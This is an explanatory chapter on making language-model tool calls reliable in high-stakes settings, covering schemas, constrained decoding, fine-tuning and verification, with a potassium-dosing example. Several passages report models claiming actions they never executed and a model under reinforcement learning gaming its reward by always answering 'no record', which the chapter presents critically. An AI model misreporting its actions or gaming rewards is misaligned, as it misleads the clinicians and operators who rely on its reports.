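# Prompting, Fine-Tuning and Verification for Reliable Tool Use by Language Models in High-Stakes Domains

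## How a model calls a tool, and what can go wrong

A large language model takes in and produces text, so it needs other software to change a booking, order a blood test or start an engineering simulation. Developers usually connect the two through tool use, also called function calling. They describe a set of operations to the model, the model writes a structured request for one of them, known as a tool call, and an ordinary program carries it out. Developers now connect models in this way to hospital records, airline reservations and design software, where a wrong call can cost money or hurt someone.

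### The life of a tool call

Before the user types anything, the developer writes a name, a short description and a schema for each tool. The schema is a machine-readable account of the tool's arguments that gives their names, types and allowed values, and specifies which ones the call must include. In *Function calling using LLMs*, Prakash (2025) builds a small shopping agent whose search tool requires a single argument, a list of strings named "keywords". The program that surrounds the model, often called the harness, places each tool's name, description and schema in the model's context (the text the model reads before it writes), along with general instructions and the user's request.

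The model then generates its reply one token, or word fragment, at a time, like any other text. If the request needs a tool, the reply is a data structure, usually in JSON, with the tool's name and a value for each argument. As Prakash stresses, the model only describes the call, and a separate program, the harness, executes it. The harness parses the JSON, checks the name against the operations it permits and runs the matching one. The result, such as a list of products or an error message, goes back into the context as more text, and the model either writes another call or answers the user.

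The model gets information about the outside system only from what the tools return, so a tool that returns "success" for a bad request gives the model false information. After the model writes a call, another program can inspect it before the software runs it.

### A potassium order with one zero too many

An example from medicine will serve throughout. Jiang, Black and colleagues (2025), in *MedAgentBench*, built a simulated electronic health record and a set of tasks for models to carry out in it. In one type of task a clinician asks the model to check a patient's latest potassium level and, if it is low, to order a replacement. The text supplied with the task gives the current time, the codes for the lab test and the drug, and a dosing rule: for every 0.1 mEq/L below the threshold, order 10 mEq of oral potassium, to reach a goal of 3.5. (The milliequivalent, mEq, is a unit for amounts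 of dissolved salts.)

Suppose the record shows 3.2 and the threshold is 3.5. The shortfall is 0.3, or three steps of 0.1, so the right dose is 30 mEq. The model instead writes the following call, shown here in simplified form with an invented patient number:

```json
{"tool": "medicationrequest.create",
 "arguments": {"patient": "S1234567",
               "drug_code": "40032-917-01",
               "dose": 300, "unit": "mEq", "route": "oral"}}
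```

A tool call can satisfy a plain schema and still order a dose of potassium ten times too high. The dose is a number, the unit is a string, every required field is present, and the drug code is the one the hospital gave. But too much potassium in the blood can stop the heart. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) puts a tenfold overdose of this kind in the highest of four harm levels, which covers permanent harm, life-sustaining intervention and death. Ghafouri assigned the levels by rule and no clinician reviewed them, but this particular rating is reasonable.

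A call has format validity if it parses and satisfies the schema. It has semantic correctness if it is the right action, with the right values, for the request and the current state of the world. A stricter schema blocks some semantically incorrect calls, but not all of them. An upper limit of 100 on the dose would stop the order above, but not an order for 40 mEq when 20 is right for the patient's level, because the right dose depends on a lab result that the schema does not contain.

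*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested how much a well-formed mistake harms the rest of a task, using simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In each test run, Gurram intercepted the model's first call and replaced one argument with a wrong value that still satisfied the schema, such as Manchester for London or another patient's number, then compared the run with a clean run of the same task by the same model. Across 1,085 such pairs from seven models, the share of wrong results rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. Where the corrupted call executed without an error, the rise was 44.7 percentage points. The models mostly did not notice the mistake and recover. The starting rate is high partly because the prompt listed the tools without their argument schemas, so the rise is more informative than either rate alone.

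### Kinds of failure

A wrong value is only one way for a call to go wrong. The table keeps to the potassium task.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The clinician wants a repeat blood test, and the model orders the drug. |
| Wrong value | The dose is 300 mEq where the rule gives 30. |
| Invented identifier | The order carries a patient number that belongs to nobody. |
| Skipped precondition | The model orders potassium without first retrieving the latest lab result. |
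| Call made when none was due | The level is 4.1, and the model orders a replacement anyway. |
| Claimed action that never ran | The model reports the order as placed but never sent it. |
| Lost response after a write | The server saves the order, the connection drops before the reply arrives, and the model sends the order again. |

An invented identifier is often easier to catch than a real one that belongs to someone else, because only the invented one will fail a lookup. Ghafouri treats the wrong patient and the wrong clinical code as separate faults, and in each case the wrong value exists in the data. A response can also be lost in the network. If the model mistakes the missing response for a failed order and submits the order again, the patient ends up with two orders.

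These failures are not confined to contrived cases. Ghafouri ran two open-weight models on the MedAgentBench tasks, plus some added medication tasks, and applied a rule-based checker to all 1,260 runs. A quarter of the runs broke at least one rule, most often because a lab check was missing, an order was incorrect, or the model reported an action it had not submitted. False reports of actions are partly caused by the harness. Gurram found that models reported tool results without having executed any call in 0 to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model. This happened mainly because the harness accepted a call and a final answer in the same reply, then ended the episode without running the call.

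### Tools that enforce the rules, and tools that do not

The effect of a bad call depends on the tool. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, distinguish permissive tools from self-enforcing ones. A permissive tool executes any well-formed call, even one that the organisation's policy forbids. Their example is an airline's cancellation tool, which checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids this because of the fare class, the timing or a leg already flown. The policy exists only as a document in the model's context. A self-enforcing tool has the rule built in. For example, a shop's cancellation tool checks that the order is still pending. If it isn't, the tool returns an error and changes nothing.

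Many real systems reject some invalid calls and accept others. In the simulated airline in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the booking software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but it accepts whatever number of paid bags the model enters, even though the policy sets the free allowance by membership status and cabin. Likewise, whether a hospital's ordering system would reject 300 mEq of potassium depends on which limits somebody has built into it.

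An error message is useful because the model can read it and try again, and an operator can count such messages. In a silent failure, a permissive tool carries out a wrong action without raising an error, so the run looks successful. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of gpt-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, on a set of airline tasks were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. The figure covers every wrong final state, not only policy breaches, and it comes from one model in one domain.

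A silent failure does more harm the longer it goes unnoticed and the harder it is to undo. An airline can usually reinstate a booking that its software cancelled by mistake, but nobody can take back a dose that a patient has swallowed.

### The remedies

Developers mostly address these failures in four ways. Schema prompting means putting the tool schemas, descriptions, examples and domain rules in the model's context and relying on the model to follow them. A related technique, constrained decoding, blocks output that would break the schema. Domain fine-tuning means training the model further on tool use in one field, by having it imitate good examples or by rewarding successful attempts. A verification layer is a component outside the acting model that can block, correct or send back a call, or reject its result. Execution grounding means accepting a claim or an action only on evidence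 from running it, such as a solver's output or the contents of a record after the write.

For the potassium order, schema prompting would include the dosing rule in the model's prompt, and fine-tuning would train the model on many such orders. A verification layer would recompute the dose from the lab result before the order went through. Execution grounding would check the patient's record afterwards to see what it now contains.

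### The test beds

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from a few public benchmarks, and they do not all score the same thing.

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) parses each call a model writes into a syntax tree and checks its structure, so it can grade calls to thousands of functions without running them. It tests calls in sequence and in parallel, and also whether a model abstains when no tool fits the request. The leaderboard began with single calls, and later versions added longer tasks. For those, the documentation of EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, describes a check of the system's state after each turn. EvalScope's edition of the fourth version has 5,106 samples, including two subsets of 240 and 884 in which the right response is to make no call. LLM Reference's *BFCL* page, a third-party tracker, lists agentic tasks as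 40% of the overall score and multi-turn tasks as 30%, so the overall score now measures more than how well a model formats calls.

In τ-bench, the model acts as a service agent for a shop (115 tasks) or an airline (50 tasks), and a second language model plays the customer. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that the policy and the customer's wishes allow only one outcome. A run succeeds if the final database matches that outcome exactly and the agent's replies contain the required information. This test is good at catching silent failures, but Yao and colleagues note that an agent can still pass if it breaks the policy by processing a return without asking the customer to confirm.

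*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated customer also has tools, such as a switch for airplane mode on a mock phone, so the agent has to talk the customer through part of the repair. The 114 telecom tasks were sampled from 2,285 generated ones, and a run passes if the final state meets conditions such as "service connected". The current version, Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which Barres dates to March 2026, corrected wrong expected actions and ambiguities in the older tasks, so scores from before and after the corrections are not strictly comparable. *τ³-Bench* also added a banking domain with 698 policy documents, where the best model at release, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of tasks.

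MedAgentBench contains records for 100 patients and 300 tasks written by two internal medicine physicians. The model may use nine functions and has eight rounds per task. Half the tasks only retrieve information, and half require a change to the record. Jiang and colleagues compare retrieved answers with reference answers and check each proposed order against hand-written rules. The best model in early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, succeeded on 69.67% of all tasks and 54% of those that change records.

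The benchmark has limits that matter for the potassium example. Its harness checks only that an order loads as JSON, then reports success to the model and saves nothing, so a model cannot confirm an order by reading the record back. Ghafouri reports that only three of the original tasks require a medication order. Ghafouri also deleted the required lab check from 38 otherwise correct runs, and the original grader passed all 38. The grader catches a tenfold dose, but it relies on rules and reference solutions prepared in advance for known tasks.

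### Success once and success every time

An average success rate does not show whether an agent is dependable. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k independent attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate is

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right].$$

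If an agent attempts two tasks five times each and succeeds five times on one and four times on the other, pass^1 is the average success rate, (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. For pass^2, six of the ten possible pairs of attempts on the harder task contain only successes, so the result is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. For pass^5, the harder task scores zero because one of its five attempts failed, so the result is 0.5. The older measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass@2 on the same data is 1. That measure suits programming, where tests can pick out the attempt that worked, but not medical orders, because the patient gets whichever order the model happens to write.

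In Reddy and colleagues' airline runs, gpt-4o-mini had a pass^1 of 29.6% and a pass^5 of 8.0%. It solved four of the fifty tasks in all five runs. Of its 74 successes, 54 were on tasks that it also failed at least once, with the same request and database.

### The dispute

Some people think that clear schemas, good prompts and training on the domain make tool calls reliable enough to act on, and that the calls will become more reliable as models improve. Others think these methods only change how likely a bad call is, so where errors could do serious harm, something outside the model must check each call before anyone relies on it.

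## The case for schemas and prompts, and what they secure

When a model makes bad tool calls, the easiest thing to change is the text that describes the tools. If two tools have similar names, or a description omits the unit of a dose, the model has to guess. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* advises giving fields clear names, adding titles and descriptions to the important ones, and testing which structure works best for the task. *Function calling*, from the model-hosting company Inference.net, suggests that developers include examples and edge cases, and state when the model should not use a tool. It also proposes an "intern test" of whether an intern could call the function correctly with only the information the model gets.

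Good schema design can also make some mistakes impossible. Inference.net gives the example of a light switch tool with separate arguments for "on" and "off", which allows a call that sets both to true. Replacing them with a single on/off argument prevents this mistake.

People who favour this approach think that many failures blamed on the model are caused by poor tool descriptions. Gurram's experiment gives them some support, because its high starting rate of wrong results was partly due to a prompt without argument schemas. A developer can rewrite a description in an afternoon, without training data or access to the model's internals, and can keep it when a better model comes out.

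The large model developers also offer strict modes, which enforce the schema while the model writes. With Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, a developer sets one flag on a tool to ensure that the arguments match the schema and the tool's name is one that exists. Anthropic gives the example of a booking system that needs a whole number of passengers. The flag ensures that its model Claude sends the number 2, when it might otherwise send "two" or "2" as text. Anthropic says there is "No need to validate and retry tool calls". OpenAI also promises that arguments will match the schema, provided that the schema uses only features OpenAI supports. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists fewer failed requests and retries among the benefits.

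Constraining a model's output to a schema can greatly improve format compliance. OpenAI reported in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) that a new GPT-4o model with Structured Outputs scored 100% on following complex schemas, while a GPT-4 model from the year before scored less than 40%. OpenAI had also trained the newer model to understand such schemas, so the constraint does not account for the whole gain.

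All these promises concern format. Anthropic, for example, guarantees that a value has the right type, but not that the value itself is right. No published author appears to claim that schemas and prompts are enough where a wrong call could injure someone. Anyone who relies on a strict mode to keep a potassium order safe is assuming that a valid call is probably correct.

### From a schema to a token mask

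Strict modes work by constrained decoding. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and a program called the decoder picks one. Left alone, the decoder can pick a token that breaks the JSON or puts text where the schema requires a number. Constrained decoding filters the tokens before the pick:

1. Software compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that describes every string the schema permits.
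2. As the model writes, the decoder keeps track of its position in the grammar and works out which tokens can legally come next.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. This filter is the token mask.
4. It picks a token, moves to the next position in the grammar and repeats the process until the object is complete.

If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other, the new probability is

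$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)\,m(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,m(u)}.$$

A schema might describe an object with one field, "dose", which must be a whole number. Once the model has written the opening bracket, the field name and the colon, the next token has to begin a number. The invented probabilities below show what the mask does at this point.

| Next token | Before the mask | After the mask |
|---|---|---|
| `"` (a quotation mark, to begin text) | 0.50 | 0 |
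| `30` | 0.30 | 0.75 |
| `300` | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| `thirty` | 0.06 | 0 |
| `}` | 0.04 | 0 |

If the decoder picks 30, the grammar next allows either another digit or the closing bracket. The mask has removed three ways to break the schema, but the odds of 30 against 300 remain three to one because the grammar contains no information about the right dose. At this step, the chance of picking the right dose rises from 0.30 to 0.75, and the chance of a tenfold overdose rises from 0.10 to 0.25. With the mask, every run places an order, including many that would otherwise have written the dose as text and been rejected with an error by the receiving software.

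Constrained decoding therefore guarantees that a completed call parses and satisfies whatever parts of the schema the grammar contains. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists three exceptions. The output may not match the schema if the model refuses a request on safety grounds or reaches its output length limit. The model can also return a value from a fixed list with different capitalisation, without any error, so it is unsafe for a list to include two codes that differ only in capitals.

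Constrained decoding now causes only a modest slowdown. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, timed two common programs for it. XGrammar compiled a schema in 4 to 8 milliseconds and mostly slowed generation by less than 4%, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average to compile and slowed most models by 9 to 13%. Complex schemas are harder to support. Anthropic accepts at most 20 strict tools in a request, stops compiling after 180 seconds, and advises developers who reach the limits to reserve strict mode for tools where a schema violation would cause real problems.

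### Whether valid calls are right calls

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran small open-weight models on the fourth version of the Berkeley leaderboard, with and without a schema constraint. For each of five random seeds, the test used 40 simple Python function calls and 40 requests that no available tool suited. A call was correct if it matched the benchmark's expected function and arguments.

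| Model | Valid, unconstrained | Valid, constrained | Correct, unconstrained | Correct, constrained | Made no call when none fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.845 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.575 | 0.915 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.555 | 0.555 | 0.790 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.545 | 0.545 | 0.460 |

Llama and Mistral already wrote valid calls every time, so the constraint added 0.0 points of accuracy. Nearly half of their valid calls were still wrong. The constraint raised Qwen3-8B's validity by 0.155 but its accuracy by only 0.055. Verma thinks the constraint fixed some calls that were right in substance but badly written, though the book does not give the item-by-item results that would settle this.

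Qwen's figures suggest that, if the constraint left already valid calls unchanged, about 35% of the repaired calls were correct, compared with 62% of the calls that were valid from the start. If so, a malformed call was a sign that its content might also be wrong, and the constraint removes that sign.

The last column varies most. Mistral called a tool in more than half of the cases where it should have called none, although its accuracy on ordinary calls was close to Llama's. A schema specifies the form of a call, so it doesn't help a model decide whether a call is needed. In the potassium task, for example, a level of 3.2 requires a call and a level of 4.1 does not.

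Current large models would do far better than these models on simple calls, so the accuracy figures do not carry over to them. The zeros are easier to generalise, because a model that already writes valid calls has no format errors for a constraint to fix.

Chavan's results look more favorable to constraints. Chavan tested five models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as extracting data from a receipt or calling a function, and scored structure and content separately. Without constraints, the models produced valid output on 11 to 14 of the tasks. With either program, every output was valid. Content scores rose too. With XGrammar, Llama-3.2-1B's score rose from 0.771 to 0.986, and Llama-3.2-3B's from 0.777 to 0.991.

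Constraints helped so much here because many of the errors were type errors. Two models wrote receipt prices as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. Once the mask ruled out text, the models wrote the right numbers, and their score on that task rose from 0 to 1. This is a real gain for anyone who extracts data with a small model.

On another task, the model had to search the web and then send an email. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote only the search call, with or without a constraint, because one call was enough to satisfy the schema. Llama-3.2-1B, under XGrammar, made both calls and got full marks, but the body of its email was a numbered list of five empty items. Chavan's score for function calls checks that the right functions and the required arguments are present, but not the argument values. The content scores may therefore be too high for uses where those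 values matter, such as setting doses. With only 14 tasks, each task changes a model's validity by about seven points.

### Accuracy lost under a constraint

So far a constraint has at worst made no difference to accuracy. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that it can also make a small model's answers worse. Ray defines the tax as the accuracy lost when a model has to answer under a constraint $c$ instead of a baseline $b$, on the same problems:

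$$\text{Tax} = \max(0,\ \text{Acc}_b - \text{Acc}_c).$$

The formula cannot give a negative tax, so a model that benefits from the constraint has a tax of zero. Ray reports the gain separately.

The clearest result comes from a calendar task. Ray asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a phone, to schedule a meeting by writing a tool call with a date, time, duration, attendee and topic. In one condition the prompt asked for JSON, and in the other the decoder enforced the schema. Both produced valid calls in all 200 cases, but the prompted calls were correct 91.5% of the time and the constrained calls 48.0%. Of the 104 wrong constrained calls, 102 were wrong only in the duration. One booked 180 minutes when the request was for 30, an error any calendar would accept.

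Ray does not explain why the duration in particular went wrong. Such a narrow pattern could come from a quirk of this model with this schema and decoder, and Ray ran the calendar task on only one model. The main experiment is broader, with 15,000 generations from three models on synthetic problems in arithmetic, logic and similar skills. In that experiment, enforcing a schema raised validity from 61.5% to 100% but lowered answer accuracy from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share of outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

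Those figures make the constraint look worse than it was in practice, because many of the prompted answers were right but in broken JSON that software could not have used. Counting only usable right answers, the two conditions nearly tied, at 12.0% and 11.0%. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better with the constraint. But a program can retry when it gets broken JSON, while usually nothing prompts it to retry after a wrong answer in valid JSON.

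Verma measured the effect of asking for JSON separately from the effect of enforcing it, using 200 school-level maths problems and five seeds, with the models' extended reasoning switched off. Asking raised accuracy by a few points for two of the three models and lowered it by a few points for the third. Enforcement then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b, although Verma considers the last figure noisy. Because the effect of enforcement differed so much between two models of the same size, a developer has to measure it on the model that will go into service.

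A likely explanation is that a strict format can force a model to write its answer before it has worked it out. Ray's remedy is to let the model solve the problem first and apply the format afterwards. In a smaller trial with four models, this gave 40.7% correct and usable answers, compared with 26.8% when the schema applied from the start. Anthropic's system already does something similar for structured answers, applying the grammar to Claude's reply but not to any reasoning before it. Large models that work this way may lose little or no accuracy, but neither Ray nor Verma tested one.

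### Putting more of the domain into the schema

Defenders of schemas can rightly reply that the schemas in these experiments contained very little about the domain, and that a developer can add more.

Numeric limits are the obvious addition, but support for them varies. The company dottxt, which makes a constrained-decoding engine, lists minimum and maximum values for numbers among its supported features. Anthropic's strict mode does not support them and returns an error if a schema contains one. A developer can instead list the permitted values, as Anthropic does in an example that allows 1 to 10 passengers. For potassium, the list could run from 10 to 100 mEq in steps of 10.

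Conditions in a schema can express more complicated rules. A July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets tool schemas contain "if/then" rules and sets of alternatives. Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, demonstrates them with a bank transfer tool that requires an approval code for transfers above $10,000. One version of the tool states this rule in its description, while the other makes it a condition in the schema, which the tool server checks after the model has written the call.

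Caldeira sent both versions a transfer of $12,500 without the code, and neither recorded the transfer, because the bank's ledger enforces the rule anyway. The first version returned only "transfer rejected", and the agent stopped. The second returned an error that named the missing field, so the agent copied the code from the prompt and the transfer went through. This is a single staged example with no success rates, but it shows a benefit that masking lacks, since the agent learns what was wrong with its call. The schema also acts as a verification layer here, because software outside the model rejects the call.

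A developer can also fill the list of allowed values from live data. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, did this for simulated factories with an ontology, a structured description of a domain's objects and how they relate. While developing the system at Siemens, Chethan asked an agent about defects at a bonding station. The database listed the station as "S4", but the agent queried "BOND-1", which did not exist. The query returned nothing, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station that had the most defect reports on the line that week.

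In the experiment, Qwen3-32B answered 72 questions across six industries. When arguments such as the station accepted any text, the model invented identifiers in 31 cases (43%). When the tool offered only values from the ontology, the model invented none and all 72 results were correct. The paper is inconsistent about 27 empty results, which its table lists separately from the 31 inventions but its text includes among them.

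The comparison overstates the ontology's advantage, as Chethan partly acknowledges. The baseline had no constraints, and Chethan expects that a plain list of valid identifiers would prevent most of the invented ones without any further knowledge about the stations. The experiment also did not include a prompt with examples of valid identifiers. Most of the factories had six stations and the largest had 14, far fewer than the number of drugs on a hospital's list. The result is still convincing on the narrow point that a model cannot guess that a bonding station is called S4, and that a list of the real names fixes this.

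### The potassium order under richer schemas

Suppose again that the patient's level is 3.2 and the right dose is 30 mEq. The table adds domain knowledge to the schema one piece at a time.

| What the schema contains | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Types and required fields | A dose of "thirty", or no patient number | 300 mEq |
| A maximum of 100, or a list of permitted doses | 300 mEq | 40 mEq |
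| Drug codes from the hospital's current list | An invented drug code | A real code for the wrong drug |
| Patient numbers from the current record | An invented patient number | Another patient's number |
| A condition that ties oral potassium to mEq | The same drug in milligrams | 40 mEq |
| One permitted dose, computed from the latest lab result | Every other dose | The right dose for a patient whose clinician only wanted a repeat test |

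The second row is well worth having because it stops the most dangerous error in the example with a single line of schema. The fourth would require a hospital to list its patients' numbers in a strict schema, which it cannot do with Anthropic. Anthropic stores compiled schemas for up to 24 hours without the privacy protections that cover messages, and tells customers to keep protected health information out of lists of allowed values. The hospital could instead remove the patient argument from the tool and have the harness fill in the number from the chart that the clinician has open. That would also prevent the model from choosing another patient.

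In the last row, software has to fetch the lab result and compute the dose before it can write the schema. The schema catches every wrong dose only because that software has already computed the right one. A hospital with such software could have it fill in the dose directly, or compare the model's dose with its own before the order goes through. Chethan's system similarly checks identifiers before a query runs. It offers the model a list of valid values, and it also looks up each identifier and rejects any that do not exist. Chethan argues that a rule that merely tells agents to use valid identifiers will fail silently.

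### Rules written in the prompt

Many rules do not fit in the schema of a single call. A schema can require a field, but it cannot make the model ask a customer for confirmation or look up a lab result before ordering a drug. Developers write such rules in the prompt as ordinary sentences, often within a long policy document.

To follow a written rule, a model has to notice that the rule applies, get the facts the rule depends on, work out what it requires and act on it even if the user wants something else. In the potassium task, the model can make a mistake in the lookup, the comparison or the arithmetic and still produce a valid call.

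Capable models often follow a simple rule. Caldeira notes that a good model running locally will often supply the approval code on the first attempt, even when only a sentence in the tool's description requires it. Caldeira had to leave the code out of the first call on purpose to make the two versions of the tool behave differently.

When rulebooks are longer, an agent also has to find the right rule. The banking tasks of *τ³-Bench* include this problem, and even the best model at release mostly failed them, though an agent can fail these tasks without breaking a rule. Ghafouri's count of rule breaches in clinical runs is more direct evidence, but it covers only two open-weight models, and stronger ones may well do better.

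A numeric limit in a prompt may have only a loose effect on a model's output. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to keep its reasoning to a given number of tokens. It used 433 on average when the limit was 256, and 735 when the limit was 1,024. In both cases the length seemed to depend more on the problem than on the instruction. This is a harsh test, because a model can't reliably count its own tokens, whereas it can compare a number with a dose limit it has read. Still, the decoder enforces only the limits that the developer puts into the grammar or the settings, so the model may exceed a limit stated only in the prompt.

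Prompted rules also work less consistently than coded ones. An if/then condition always returns the same result for the same call, whereas a model with the same policy in its context can complete a task in one run and fail it in the next, as gpt-4o-mini often did on the airline tasks.

Caldeira advises developers to list the business rules that exist only in descriptions and move them into schemas that software can check. This works well for rules about the arguments of a single call, such as a maximum dose or a required approval code. It helps much less with rules about what must happen before the call or whether to make the call at all. If the model orders potassium without looking at the lab result, the order can still satisfy every condition in the schema.

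## The case for training the model on the domain

Fine-tuning can train a model to do things that a schema cannot enforce, such as looking up a lab result before ordering a drug. It does this by changing the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it writes.

The best argument for fine-tuning is that nobody has written down everything a model needs to know about a real system. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (Knorr, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in health records. FHIR, the main standard for exchanging such records, fixes the types of record and the way software requests them, but it leaves room for local conventions. Two hospitals can store the same clinical fact in different fields or under different codes. A query that fits the standard but not the local convention may return nothing, without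 an error, as happened when Chethan's agent asked for a factory station by the wrong name. A model that has queried the same server thousands of times in training can learn which fields and codes that server uses.

Fine-tuning also adds nothing to the cost of a call, since the developer pays for it once and every later call benefits without a second model or an extra check. It can also make calls cheaper. In *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) tuned a model of 4 billion parameters in about ten hours on a single graphics processor, and the model wrote 60% fewer tokens on office tasks than before tuning.

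Finally, training can influence decisions that a schema leaves open, such as whether to call a tool, ask the user a question or decline. Hospitals have a further reason to consider training, because privacy rules often require them to run a model on their own computers, which usually means an open-weight model. Knorr and colleagues note that such models tend to do worse than closed ones on health records unless someone specialises them.

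### Learning from examples

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects examples of good behaviour and trains the model to reproduce them. For the potassium task, an example would contain the clinician's request, a call that fetches the latest potassium level, the result of 3.2, and an order for 30 mEq. The training program goes through the example token by token and adjusts the weights to make each token the model should have written more probable. It minimises the loss

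$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t \in A} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $A$ contains only the positions where the model writes. The lab result stays in the context but outside $A$, because the model should learn to respond to a lab result and not to make one up.

In the earlier example, constrained decoding left 30 three times as likely as 300. Supervised training can shift those odds because the loss falls as the model gives the correct token a higher probability. The token 30 adds 1.20 to the loss at a probability of 0.30, but only 0.11 at 0.90. Whether the model learns the dosing rule, or merely that low potassium goes with the number 30, depends on how varied the examples are.

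Many developers leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Kovalenko and Redchych added 26 million weights, less than 1% of the model.

### Learning from attempts

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score them, but no worked examples. The model attempts a task, a grader gives the attempt a reward, and training makes the tokens of good attempts more probable. The usual method for tool use is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task with one another. If attempt $i$ in a group gets reward $r_i$, its advantage is

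$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Suppose the model attempts the potassium task eight times, and the grader gives 1 for a correct order and 0 for anything else. If two attempts succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the two successes and lowers it for the six failures. If seven attempts had succeeded, each would have an advantage of only 0.38 and the one failure would have −2.65, so training would push hardest against the rare mistake. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The full method also limits how far one update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

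The advantage applies to the whole attempt, so an attempt that succeeds by luck counts as a good one. Suppose that in one of the two successful attempts, the model guessed 30 mEq without fetching the lab result, and the grader checks only the order. Training then reinforces skipping the lookup as strongly as ordering the right dose. MedAgentBench's original grader does not detect a missing lab check, so training a model against it would carry this risk.

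### The health-record study

Knorr and colleagues used GRPO with groups of eight to train Qwen3-8B on FHIR-AgentBench, a set of clinicians' questions about real, de-identified hospital records. The model had one tool that fetched all of a patient's records of a given type and another that ran Python code on them. To answer a question about an intravenous drug, for example, it had to fetch the patient's prescriptions, filter and sort them, and follow a reference from the right prescription to the record that names the drug.

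The table gives the share of 424 validation questions that each model answered correctly in this setup. For the Qwen models, Knorr and colleagues ran each question five times and also counted how many each model answered correctly at least once.

| Model | Correct on average | Correct at least once in five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 39.3% | 68.6% |
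| o4-mini | 46.9% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.9% | not reported |
| GLM-5 | 58.7% | not reported |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 76.7% | 79.7% |

Knorr and colleagues mainly compare their trained model, which scored 77%, with o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025 that scored 50%. The 50% comes from the original FHIR-AgentBench paper, and o4-mini scored slightly lower with Knorr and colleagues' tools. This comparison mixes the effect of training with the differences between the two models. The untrained Qwen3-8B is the better baseline because it had the same tools and was allowed twice as many turns per question. Training added 57 points over that baseline, so the tools cannot explain the gain.

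As the last column shows, training enabled the model to answer questions that it had never got right in five tries, and it brought the model's average close to its best of five. Before training, its best of five was far above its average because it could answer many questions that it usually got wrong. The trained model still failed about a fifth of the questions every time, so running it several times and taking a vote could not have raised its score above 79.7%.

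A model can also earn reward in training without learning the task. For 110 of the 424 questions, the right answer is that no matching record exists. A model that always gave this answer could score about 26%, more than the untrained Qwen3-8B scored. Knorr and colleagues saw the model learn this answer first, because it was the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later learn to work with the data. The choice of training groups also mattered. Two versions of the method reached 64% and 62%, while a third, trained without groups in which all eight attempts had the same result, reached 77%.

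Training may not have been the only way to get these results. Knorr and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt short, with four general rules and no notes on how the server stores its data. A page of such notes might have closed part of the gap, but they did not test one, nor did they test the strongest closed models of 2026. The training and validation questions concerned the same 100 patients on one server, so the results do not show how the model would do at another hospital, where local practices would differ.

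The tasks only involved reading records, so in the potassium example the trained model has practised fetching the level of 3.2 but not deciding on a dose or placing an order. A language model assigned the rewards by comparing each answer with a reference. It agreed with a physician on 96.2% of the answers the physician reviewed, so some rewards may have been wrong. Knorr and colleagues consider 77% well below what autonomous clinical use would require.

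### The choice of method and the choice of data

In *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?*, Laskar, Fu and Bhushan TN (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning under matched conditions. They trained six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on three public tool-calling datasets (xLAM, ToolACE and Glaive) and tested each model on held-out examples from all three. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on half the data followed by GRPO on the other half.

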